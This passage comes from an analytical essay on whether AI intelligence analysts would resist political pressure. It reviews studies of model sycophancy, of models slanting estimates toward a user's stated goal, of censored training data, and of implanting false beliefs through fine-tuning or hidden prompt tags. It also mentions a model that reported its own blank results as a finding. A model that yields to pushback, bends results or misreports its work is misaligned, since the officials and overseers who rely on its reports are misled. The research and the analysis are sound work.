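Models look much worse in medical conversations than on trivia and puzzles. For *MedPRESS* (2026), Joy and Farhan wrote 600 dialogues in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, for instance that a worrying symptom needs no doctor. The patient first asks about it, then cites his own experience, then the opinion of friends and family, then articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% of first replies to 75.7% of fifth replies. It jumped to 58.5% once the patient cited his own experience. It fell to 39.0% when he brought in friends and family, but only because nearly half the replies then took no clear position.

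Most of the 20 models were small or old, but that can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested in both. In the first, it almost never gave up a known fact, and no model gave up more than 5.8% of simple clinical facts. In Joy and Farhan's dialogues, it agreed with the unsafe belief in 66.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate, at 21.9%.

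The form of the pressure probably accounts for some of the gap. A patient who reports his own experience gives the model what looks like evidence about his case. So does a policymaker who has met the foreign president, talked to the allies and read an article on the plane. The grading was also strict, since a reply full of warnings still counted as unsafe if it supported the belief. An explicit instruction not to be sycophantic lowered unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% and delayed it by just under one turn on average.

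In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models in a role closer to an analyst's. Each model gave a verdict, such as whether a text was toxic or written by an AI, and then faced up to ten turns of objections. Merely asking again, or trivially changing the prompt, altered 2–9% of verdicts, so a policymaker who kept restarting the conversation would sometimes get a welcome answer by luck.

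The most effective scripted objection was a claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, which was more effective than a claim of expertise. Over time, a second AI model that tailored each objection to the conversation was more effective still, and about half of the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn. The headline figure for this kind of pressure is higher, at 62–91% depending on the task, apparently because it counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models changed it.

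*Jagged Judges* compared how models respond to pushback on yes-or-no questions and on a five-point scale. On yes-or-no questions, the models tended to give in at the first objection or not at all, much as they had in the puzzle experiment. On the five-point scale, their verdicts shifted gradually. Mild doubt moved 0.5% of verdicts by two points or more after one turn, but 12.3% after ten. Intelligence assessments also come with degrees of confidence, so a policymaker who wanted "unlikely" to become "likely" might gain by persisting, even if he would gain little on a yes-or-no question.

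When the models changed their verdicts, they usually moved away from the right answer. They did so in 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure and 70% under the tailored objections. These figures are a little less damning than they sound, because a model that is usually right on yes-or-no questions would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones even if it changed its mind at random. Still, the objections evidently did little to help the models find mistakes.

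The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, which inflates the rates. In the one dataset where they also tested ordinary items, scripted objections changed verdicts less often on those than on borderline ones, by 5 to 13 percentage points, but tailored objections were equally effective on both. Models were most likely to change their verdicts on items where the nine models had initially disagreed, which is relevant to governments because leaders rarely commission assessments of questions on which everyone agrees.

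Reasoning also seems to have helped here. The three models that ran with reasoning switched on kept the most verdicts, and Grok-4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning and 65% without. No human judges went through the same ten turns, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, argues that AI agents will be more sycophantic than chatbots because they go through many rounds of feedback and revision, and each round is another chance to drift towards agreement. This is a plausible worry for an agency that plans to have officers supervise teams of agents, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because it tested six older models that used no tools and carried out no extended task. The models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They changed 4–11% of their answers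 when the user asked them to reconsider, and 15–34% when the user told them they were wrong.

Jittham's figures are also inconsistent. Models went from right to wrong in about 19% of trials and from wrong to right in about 6%, which should have cut accuracy by 13 percentage points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points. The results don't support the paper's claim that more capable models drift more. The idea is worth testing with real agents working through a real file.

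### Newer models and different vendors

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models from 13 vendors on nine short scenes, each with four user messages he wrote in advance. In one scene, a user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, a user wants encouragement to quit his job and become a day trader. In a third, a researcher asks for a methods paragraph that reports only the five of eight study sites that support her claims, a kind of cherry-picking that would be familiar in intelligence services. Parikh decided beforehand which position a model should keep in each scene, and counted the model as folding if it gave up that position at any turn.

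Newer, more capable models tended to fold less. Parikh ranked the models by how often they folded and by their score on a public capability index. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64 on the first three scenes and −0.69 on six he added later. A value of −1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always folded less. Release date predicted folding about equally well, and because newer models are also more capable, his data cannot separate the two effects. This result is encouraging because earlier work had found that larger models were more sycophantic.

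Differences between vendors were not statistically significant on the first three scenes but were large on the other six, where Anthropic's models folded 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. Much of that gap comes from one scene, in which a student in the last semester of nursing school plans to drop out and run an online shop. After the model urges caution twice, she asks it to just be happy for her. Every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model in the test then apologised for dwelling on the risks. Seven of the nine OpenAI models released in 2026 folded in this scene and no other.

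None of those models told the student anything false, and Parikh accepts that a reasonable person might have replied as they did. But an analyst who stops warning a minister because the minister is tired of hearing it also says nothing false. When the model gave in during the day-trading and nursing scenes, it usually withdrew its warning without endorsing the plan. A test that checked only for false statements would pass all of these replies.

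The vendors rank differently in other experiments. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged correct answers to factual multiple-choice questions up to eight times in different ways. Eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. The exception was Claude 4.5, which changed its answer at some point in 347 of 664 conversations, compared with 33 of 578 for GPT-5.1. Anthropic's models of the same generation had held their position every time in Parikh's six later scenes, so a model that stays firm on life advice can evidently still give way on multiple-choice questions.

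Models can differ just as much within a single subject. On contested policy, Yang and colleagues found that Grok-4.3 adopted the user's stance in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. The language of the conversation can also matter. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, a Qwen model abandoned 64% of its correct answers under pressure in English and 10% in Japanese, although it was more accurate in English. A GPT model in the same test resisted the pressure in every language. An agency therefore could not safely choose a vendor based on one public score.

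A model's resistance to a single challenge may also be a poor guide to how it handles a long argument. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) challenged models with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that nobody is entitled to confidence in any claim. Of the four models they tested over several turns, the one that best withstood the first argument deteriorated most when a second followed. Human annotators often disagreed about what counted as giving in, so the result is only suggestive.

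### Rank, expertise and documents

Human analysts certainly notice the difference between a president and an ordinary user, but it is less clear whether models do. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, with the user's opinion in the same message as the question. A wrong opinion lowered every model's accuracy. Whether the user claimed to be an expert or admitted he wasn't one changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. Telling the model that the user would be evaluating its response had a similarly small effect. That was the closest the experiment came to testing the effect of official seniority, but an evaluator is not very similar to a senior official.

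The word "we" had a much larger effect. When the user wrote that "we" thought the answer was X and asked what "we" thought, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than when the user gave no opinion. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. The "we" result may be partly an artefact, since a model could reasonably take the question as a request to repeat the group's view. The finding is still a concern for intelligence work, because agencies normally introduce their conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess".

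Models may defer more to a recognised rank than to a user's own claim of expertise. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) attributed wrong medical answers to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician, and found that models deferred more to the senior ones. They argue that studies with weaker results described levels of skill instead of recognised positions, and relied on users' claims about themselves, which anyone can make. If they are right, telling an AI analyst that the national security adviser holds a view could influence it more than saying "I am an expert" would. Neither experiment used government ranks, so this remains a guess.

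A policymaker can push back by citing a document instead of someone's rank. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a one-line note to trivia questions that attributed a particular wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, this overturned 45–88% of the answers that had been right. In most of the models, the note overturned more right answers than a user who said he was an expert and fairly sure of the same wrong answer.

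Kumar and Chopra then suppressed the internal signal associated with a source's endorsement in some of the open models. In three models this reduced agreement with wrong sources by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points and had much less effect on agreement with users. Suppressing the signal associated with users mainly reduced agreement with users. So a developer could train a model to resist pressure from its users and leave it just as credulous about claims from official sources. People in intelligence services have made this mistake too, trusting Curveball's reports for years.

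*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models deferred more to a wrong claim when it was backed by several authorities rather than one, and when it came after the question rather than before it. A minister could do both without trying to manipulate the model, by asking for an assessment and then adding that the ambassador, the defence staff and an allied service all expect an invasion.

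### When the policymaker knows something

All three of those bodies may be right. The minister may also have spoken to the neighbouring president that morning. An analyst or a model that ignored this would be doing its job badly. Proper updating means changing an answer because of new information, by about as much as that information justifies.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much that is. Suppose an AI analyst puts the chance that the troops on the border are only exercising at 30%, and the minister says he is sure that they are. The rule is

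new odds = old odds × (chance he would say so if it is an exercise ÷ chance he would say so if it is an invasion)

A 30% probability that it is an exercise means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If the minister is moderately well informed, he might say this 80% of the time when it is an exercise and 40% of the time when it isn't. His statement then doubles the odds to 0.86, which raises the probability to 46%.

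Suppose he says it twice more without adding anything. The probability should stay at 46%, because a man who has said he is sure will say so again whether or not he is right. If the model counted each repetition as new evidence, it would double the odds three times in all and arrive at 77%. If the minister has already promised the public that there will be no war, he would call it an exercise whether or not it was one. The ratio is then close to 1, so even his first objection should leave the estimate at about 30%. Rovner expects leaders in this position to press hardest, so the most insistent objections may often carry the least information.

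By this standard, some of the concessions in the experiments look more forgivable. A model that can't solve a puzzle has some reason to listen to a user who seems to know the answer. It would still do better to say it can't confirm the claim, which a policymaker would need to know.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much factual sycophancy is ordinary updating in which the model gives a bare assertion too much weight. They tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models followed wrong claims from experts, reference works and search tools as well as from users, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy-looking source gave different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers tended to adopt the source's.

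The researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The models still followed the user's mistake about as often as before, whereas people who flatter their boss generally behave differently when he is absent. This fits the view that the models' agreement doesn't depend on trying to please anyone in particular. It also suggests that an AI analyst could slant a draft toward a policymaker's opinion if that opinion was in the prompt, even with no reason to expect him to read the draft.

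This account raises a problem for anyone who wants a model that holds firm. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often each model changed its answer to match a user with how often it did so to match a credible source. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source gave the right answer, so changing was correct.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source |
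|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A good analyst would score low in the first column and high in the second, and neither model comes close. Opus did better than Sonnet in the first column, but it was nearly as unlikely to accept a good source as an unsupported opinion. Sonnet accepted almost everything users told it.

Attempts to stop models from giving in to users tended to make them worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to follow both users and reliable sources, even when the instructions mentioned only users. In two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 internal weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with users, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they became worse at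 accepting corrections from credible sources. An agency that tuned its AI analyst this way to stop it from giving in to ministers might find that it had also become slower to accept a new satellite report.

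## The case that AI analysts would be harder to pressure

The immunity argument is that AI analysts would withstand political pressure better than people because leaders have nothing to threaten them with. For example, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council lost his job after standing by the assessment of Tren de Aragua, but an AI analyst in his place would have had no job to lose.

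Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so this version combines points that different people have made. Most advocates of AI in intelligence support it for other reasons. For example, Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* recommends AI because it is fast, works at scale and could fill the gaps left by experienced staff who took buyouts. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) comes closer to the argument here. In it, Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired lieutenant colonels who work at the US Army's staff college, propose that developers build an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would be "incorruptible" and immune to a leader's charisma.

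Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, makes the case most briefly: "You can't send an AI to the gulag." In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari warns that dictators should be terrified of a subordinate they have "no chance of controlling". He is worried about AI taking power, which is a different matter from whether it would tell a ruler the truth.

At its strongest, the immunity argument has five premises:

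- An AI analyst has no salary, security clearance, promotion or reputation to lose.
- It belongs to no faction within an agency.
- It need not know who is asking, because the agency can remove the leader's name and opinion from the question.
- It can answer the same question a thousand times, so an odd answer should stand out from the rest.
- The agency can log every exchange, so a leader who leans on the AI leaves a record.

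If all of this holds, a leader who wants a different answer has to tamper with the system or overrule it openly, and both are riskier than showing displeasure to a human briefer.

### Nothing to lose

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from the stock market. Analysts at investment banks have a reason to rate companies favorably, since those companies may become the bank's clients. *Human Versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) compared these analysts with "robo-analysts", computer programs that rate shares with some human help. The programs were less likely to recommend companies that might bring in banking business. According to The Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you've got robo-analysts?*, 24% of the programs' ratings were "sell", against 6% for traditional analysts. The programs were also less optimistic than independent research firms, which have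 no banking business to protect, so conflicts of interest explain only part of the difference.

These were older systems, and nothing suggests that anyone trained them to give answers clients liked. The study shows that analysis can become less biased when career incentives disappear and nothing replaces them, but in a language model, preference training may replace those incentives.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested this more directly. It notes that models "face no career incentives" to find surprising results and have no pet theories to defend, which might make them less biased than human researchers. Allen and Peterson invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others, so that they would know the right answer. In these records, the mergers had raised prices by about 4.2% on average by the end of the period. Fourteen models analysed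 the data, most of them 30 times for each of three wordings of the request. In one, the user wanted to "determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, he wanted to "show that" they do or that they do not.

Four of the leading models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, reported a much smaller effect when the user wanted to show that there was none. The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording often changed their results the most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and can better infer which result the user wants. They found the same pattern after relabelling the hospitals as shops.

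"I want to show" is close to an order to argue one side, so a model that took it that way was arguably doing what the user asked. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present an estimate charitably without changing the number. That seems right for an intelligence service, where the reader may never see the request that produced the estimate. The link between capability and bending estimates is less certain, because it rests on 14 models that are now about a year old. Parikh found that newer models resist a user's objections better, but the users in this experiment never objected. No human analysts did the same task, so the result can't show that people would have resisted better.

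Still, the models had no careers and they bent anyway. Removing the fear of punishment doesn't remove the bias.

An AI analyst has no livelihood to lose, which removes one real problem. A director who wants candour from human analysts has to convince them that they won't be punished for it. Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* quotes Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, promising analysts that she would not retaliate "if you don't tell me what I want to hear". Such a promise lasts only as long as the director stays in office. An AI analyst doesn't need one. Even if an agency drops a model for giving an unwelcome answer, its replacement has no livelihood to worry about.

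But a government can replace a model or have it retuned, which may be easier than firing a person. The removal of the acting chair made the news, whereas a change of model would look like routine procurement. A leader who kept replacing models until he found an agreeable one would get much the same service as a leader who promoted only yes-men, even though no model had ever given in to a threat.

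### No faction, but a lot of reading

Loyalty to an agency and to its past judgments often distorts human analysis. The CIA's economic analysts, for example, defended their view of Sihanoukville for years. An AI analyst has no colleagues to let down, and the agency can start a new conversation in which the AI has no earlier answer to defend.

However, it has learned from texts by people who had both. Cooper (2024), a US Army intelligence officer, warns in *AI and Intelligence Analysis* that a model trained on an agency's finished reports will absorb their biases and may pass them on in new reports, which then join the archive. Cooper also describes the "conception" that Israeli intelligence held before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. After Israel's victory in 1967, its analysts assumed that Egypt and Syria would not attack without each other, without missiles that could reach Israeli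 airfields and cities, or without Soviet air defences. They interpreted incoming reports using these assumptions, and the attack surprised them. A model trained on their reports from those six years would have learned the conception as fact.

Reports written under pressure are also a problem, because the pressure rarely shows in the text. The Vietnam estimate of November 1967 doesn't mention that Carver had accepted its figures to end a quarrel. A model could learn the low total from it, and perhaps also the habit of burying an awkward admission.

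An agency could label such reports as unreliable or leave them out, and Cooper recommends scrubbing the training data. But someone has to decide what to scrub. If the CIA removed the 19 reports it retracted or revised in 2026, its critics would say it was adding bias.

### Questions without a name

Human analysts nearly always have some hint of what a leader thinks, if only from the news. But an agency could give an AI analyst a neutral version of the question without saying who asked it. This is probably the most useful protection against pressure that AI analysts offer, because it works even with a model that would otherwise agree with its user.

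A question can reveal which answer a leader wants even when the leader isn't named. Removing Stephen Miller's name from his question about Venezuela would not have hidden which answer he needed. Allen and Peterson changed the results just by mentioning a goal in their prompts, without naming anyone or stating a belief.

So someone has to rewrite the question as well as remove the name. If an official does this, the leader can pressure him instead. A second model could do the rewriting, and the agency could keep the original for comparison. Some useful context would disappear either way, and an AI analyst that receives only sanitised questions could write the kind of unused papers Gates complained about.

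### Asking until the answer changes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose an AI analyst would call the troops on the border an exercise in 10% of runs and an invasion force in the other 90%. A minister who wants to hear "exercise" can have his staff run the question repeatedly and keep the answer he likes. If the runs are independent, then

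chance of at least one wanted answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of the wanted answer in one run and n is the number of runs. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

| Wanted answer in a single run | At least once in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% |

The minister doesn't have to argue with the AI or threaten anyone. He may not even know that his staff did it.

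An answer picked this way is also weak evidence. Suppose the AI analyst answers "exercise" in 80% of runs when the troops are exercising, and in 10% when they are about to invade. If staff run the question once and report the result, an answer of "exercise" multiplies the odds of an exercise by 8. If they run it ten times looking for that answer, they will almost always find it when the troops are exercising, but they will also find it 65% of the time when the troops are about to invade. The picked answer therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. A minister who started at even odds should be 89% sure of an exercise after the single run and 61% sure after the picked answer, but the two documents would look the same to him.

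Real runs are not fully independent, because a misleading report in the file will mislead the model every time. In *Jagged Judges*, 2–9% of verdicts changed when the question was asked again, but these figures are averages. A model probably wavers on some questions and never on others, so repeated asking would work best on close questions, which leaders tend to fight over.

Leaders can also shop around among human analysts for the answer they want. When one CIA office refused to give Rostow a list of good news from Vietnam, he got it from another. Human analysts also vary widely. Allen and Peterson cite a project in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from a slight reduction in the odds of an event to nearly a tripling, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread. But commissioning 29 teams takes months, and everyone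 on the teams whose answers are rejected knows what they found. Fifty runs of a model might take an afternoon, and there would be no analysts who knew their findings had been rejected.

An agency can use the same property to protect itself. If it always runs a question ten times and reports the majority answer, an answer with a 10% chance of appearing in each run will be the majority in only about one of every 7,000 sets of ten. This guards against luck, but a loaded question that shifts most of the runs will also shift the majority.

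It also depends on the agency keeping the other nine answers. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls for analytic standards to cover "prompt traceability", the data that went into an AI system, and the reasons for choosing the model. With that record, an investigator could see that staff had asked 50 times. Kent's emails became evidence only because someone leaked them, so an automatic log would be an improvement. But the agency would own the log, would probably classify it, and could decide who reads it. A leader who knew about the log could also keep pressure out of it by phoning the person writing the prompts.

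### Building an AI to dissent

Developers could counter any tendency of models to agree by building one to disagree. Woolley and McConnell want their Chief Skeptic to reject vague phrases such as "we feel strongly" and demand a probability. It would also apply the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method described by the CIA's Richards Heuer, by listing several explanations and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. They believe this would have "systematically dismantled" the case for Iraqi weapons by making policymakers consider whether Saddam was bluffing.

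That is too optimistic. The method might well have helped with the aluminium tubes, since analysts would have had to write down that the tubes matched Iraq's rockets. But the same analysis would have counted Curveball's fabrications as strong evidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and an AI could not have questioned him. The war also went ahead even though the classified estimate contained dissents.

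The idea of a Chief Skeptic has a human precedent in the original devil's advocate, a Catholic official who assembled every argument against making someone a saint. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes an American effort to create a similar position in the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s. Most histories pass over it and concentrate on Team B, the hardliners' challenge to the Soviet estimates. Team B was organised dissent, but it also worked as pressure. A leader could use a Chief Skeptic to apply pressure too, by turning it only on assessments he dislikes.

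Another weakness of an AI that always objects is that the objection itself should not change anyone's estimate of whether a plan is sound, for the same reason that a minister's third repetition should not. Only the particular facts it raises are useful, and a busy leader may stop reading before reaching them. The AI would be more useful if an agency ran it on every important assessment, including welcome ones, and required a written answer to its best point, though the operator could still switch it off.

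### The people who handle the draft

Managers who edit and deliver an AI analyst's work still have careers to protect, and pressure has often worked on managers when it failed on analysts. During the Vietnam War, Carver and Helms gave up the CIA's higher count of enemy forces, and a drafter immune to pressure would not have stopped them.

Managers can also shield analysts from pressure. Robert Hutchings chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2003 to 2005, after the decision to invade Iraq. He had no say over the war, but he said he held himself accountable for "telling truth to power and protecting those under my authority", as quoted by AEI, an American think tank. An AI analyst doesn't need that protection for itself, but a manager still has to pass on its draft unchanged.

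### What an overruled analyst can do

A person whose superiors overrule him has several options, and an AI analyst has weaker versions of some of them.

| Option | A person | An AI analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Record a dissent | Can ask for a footnote | Can include one in a draft, if the editor keeps it |
| Complain to an ombudsman | Can report pressure outside the chain of command | Cannot, unless the agency gives it a channel |
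| Refuse or resign | Can walk out, at a personal cost | Can decline a request, but staff can run it again or use another model |
| Testify | Can describe events from memory | Can answer new questions, but investigators need the logs |

Human analysts' options for resisting pressure are weaker than they look. American standards provide for dissent channels and footnotes, but Curlee notes that the intelligence agencies' ombudsman sits inside the office of the director of national intelligence, who may be the source of the pressure. She calls this "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". An officer who loses a clearance for whistleblowing can appeal to an advisory panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its findings. In a discussion among former officials summarised in Steady State's *Politicization of Intelligence*, Larry Pfeiffer advised analysts to exhaust internal and oversight channels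 first, but accepted that a free press is also a check on power.

Resignation is persuasive partly because of what the analyst gives up. When he loses a salary and a career over an assessment, outsiders have reason to think he means it. An AI analyst has nothing to lose, which protects it from threats but also prevents it from sending that signal. A leader can therefore more easily dismiss its objections as a quirk of the software.

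A human analyst's testimony is also hard to replace. A congressional committee could question the same version of the model if the agency had kept it, but the model would answer without a memory of what happened, so its explanation of why an assessment changed could be wrong. It also could not describe a conversation that officials had in a corridor.

Storing the AI analyst's first draft could help with this. The agency would save the AI's answer to a neutral version of the question before any policymaker or manager saw it, in a place where none of them could alter it. Anyone who later changed the judgment would have to explain why in writing. Curlee proposes a similar rule for finished reports, under which an agency that recalls or substantially revises one would have to give written reasons, inform the congressional intelligence committees and preserve any dissents. Extending this to an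 AI's first draft would take little extra work, and it has an advantage over storing people's drafts. A human analyst who knows that investigators may read his first draft has a reason to write it cautiously, but a model can't take the archive into account if it hasn't been told about it.

The draft would be as useful as a dissent only if it reached the reader. A policymaker sees a footnote while he is deciding, but a stored file may go unread until a historian finds it years later. One solution would be to print both numbers, such as "60% likely; first draft 35%", with the reason for the change. The reason would often be good, because first drafts contain mistakes, as when GPT-6 Astra reported its own blank results as a finding, and new evidence may arrive between versions.

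A stored draft also cannot reveal pressure that came before it. If the question was loaded or the training data slanted, the first draft will already be biased and may match the final version exactly.

### Which kinds of pressure remain

The immunity argument holds for retaliation and for the part of anticipatory self-censorship that comes from fear. Fear of a general's reaction won't lead an AI analyst to leave a graph out of a briefing, but the general can still delete the graph. Officials can also still ask loaded questions and cherry-pick, and asking repeatedly makes cherry-picking easier.

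The best-documented cases suggest that this advantage is limited. In the Tren de Aragua case, the human analysts held firm without any immunity. Over Vietnam, the managers gave way more than the analysts did. Over Iraq, most analysts believed what they wrote. Analysts' fear doesn't seem to have decided any of the three, but these cases are well documented partly because people argued in writing. Frightened analysts who wrote nothing would have left historians much less evidence, and an AI analyst would help most in those cases.

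## Shaping an AI analyst through its data, training and instructions

A leader who can't frighten an AI analyst may still be able to have someone change it. Its answers depend on the text it first learned from, any further training, its system prompt, the files it can search and the wording of the task. Different people control these, and some of them work for other governments.

| Control point | Who holds it | Effort | How long a change lasts | Who could notice |
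|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes enough of the text it collects | A new model for a developer, years of press control for a government | The life of the model, and perhaps its successors | Outsiders who compare models or languages |
| Further training | The developer, or an agency with its own copy of the model | A training run, perhaps days of work | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Someone who still has the earlier version |
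| System prompt | Whoever operates the system | Minutes | Until the next edit | Anyone with permission to read it |
| Searchable files | The agency's managers | One order | Until someone restores the files | People who remember what was there |
| Wording of the task | The person asking | Seconds | One answer | Anyone who sees the request |

Changes that are easier to make are generally easier to find and undo. Anyone with access to a system prompt can read it in a minute, but nobody can read directly from a trained model what its training data left out. Deleting files is the exception, because it takes only one order and leaves no text to inspect.

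### Censored training data

Governments were shaping language software before anyone proposed using it as an analyst. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two sources of Chinese text that developers used at the time. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. The domestic alternative, Baidu Baike, reviews every edit before publishing it, makes editors register under their real names and lets them cite only government media on sensitive subjects such as national leaders. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a Baidu Baike page on the June Fourth Movement of 1989, they got an error message. But Baidu Baike was 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia, so developers had a technical reason to prefer it.

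Yang and Roberts examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Researchers can use these numbers to measure whether "democracy" is closer to "stability" or to "chaos". The embeddings from the two encyclopedias differed significantly on democracy, freedom, protest and the Communist Party. They then built programs that rated news headlines as positive or negative. No censor had intervened in the programs, which learned from the same headlines and differed only in their embeddings, yet they rated headlines about elections and the party differently.

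Today's models learn from far more text, but Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found signs of the same influence. They searched a large public training set for passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

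To see what such text does, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the new version denied it. The researchers caution in Good Authority that models give more weight to documents they were trained on recently. The same articles scattered through an ordinary training set would probably have less effect.

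Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, after translation into one language. When the question was about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for other questions. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, the less free the press was, the more models favoured the government when asked in the local language. This is only a correlation, and people in those countries might write more patriotically for other reasons. It has not faded with newer models. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

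An American agency could therefore buy an American model, run it honestly and still get a mild version of Beijing's view when an analyst asks about China in Chinese. The agency could easily check for this by asking every important question in two languages, although it would miss any slant present in both. A government that wanted to slant its own AI analyst this way would need years of control over its press, or a developer willing to filter the training data.

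### Implanting a belief

Further training is quicker and more precise. Agencies have good reasons to use it, since a model trained on an agency's reports should use its format and vocabulary. But developers can also use it to teach a model something false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. An AI model wrote news articles, textbooks and academic papers set in that world. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

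The trained model used the false claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven. Its belief weakened only slightly when the researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. When a second AI argued against the claim for four turns, the model usually kept its position and often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Letting another model reason for longer didn't help either, although the researchers tested only up to roughly a thousand words of reasoning.

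The method worked well for plausible claims about recent events, such as an invented report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. It was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The researchers also trained detectors on a smaller model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The detectors caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before then. Intelligence services ask mostly about recent foreign events, and the detectors are worst at catching false claims about such events, which the method implants well.

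An agency might do something similar by accident. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the beliefs spread so widely, and an agency's archive can repeat one mistaken judgment in cables, briefings, summaries and annual reviews. A model trained on American intelligence reports from 2002 could have come to believe firmly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

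These models may not deeply believe the claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that they could be playing a role, or could apply the claims only in some contexts. A policymaker would receive the same wrong assessment either way. The difference matters more to an investigator, who might be able to get a role-playing model to drop the role. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, which is easier than giving a model a whole political outlook.

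A false claim in the prompt usually has a shallower effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when Qwen3-8B, a small model, went along with such a claim, it almost always named the prompt as its source. This is useful in an analyst because the reader can see where the claim came from.

They then trained the habit away to build better safety tests. They fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a special tag containing its fact. Afterwards, they put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 86% of answers, up from 9% before the training. The model gave up these new beliefs under pushback more often than models trained on a single fact gave up theirs. Still, an agency with such a model could add a belief by typing one line, and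 readers of the assessment would often see no sign of it.

### How Grok came to look up its owner's opinions

The clearest publicly documented case of someone adjusting a model's politics through its system prompt is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction and that its chief engineer said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

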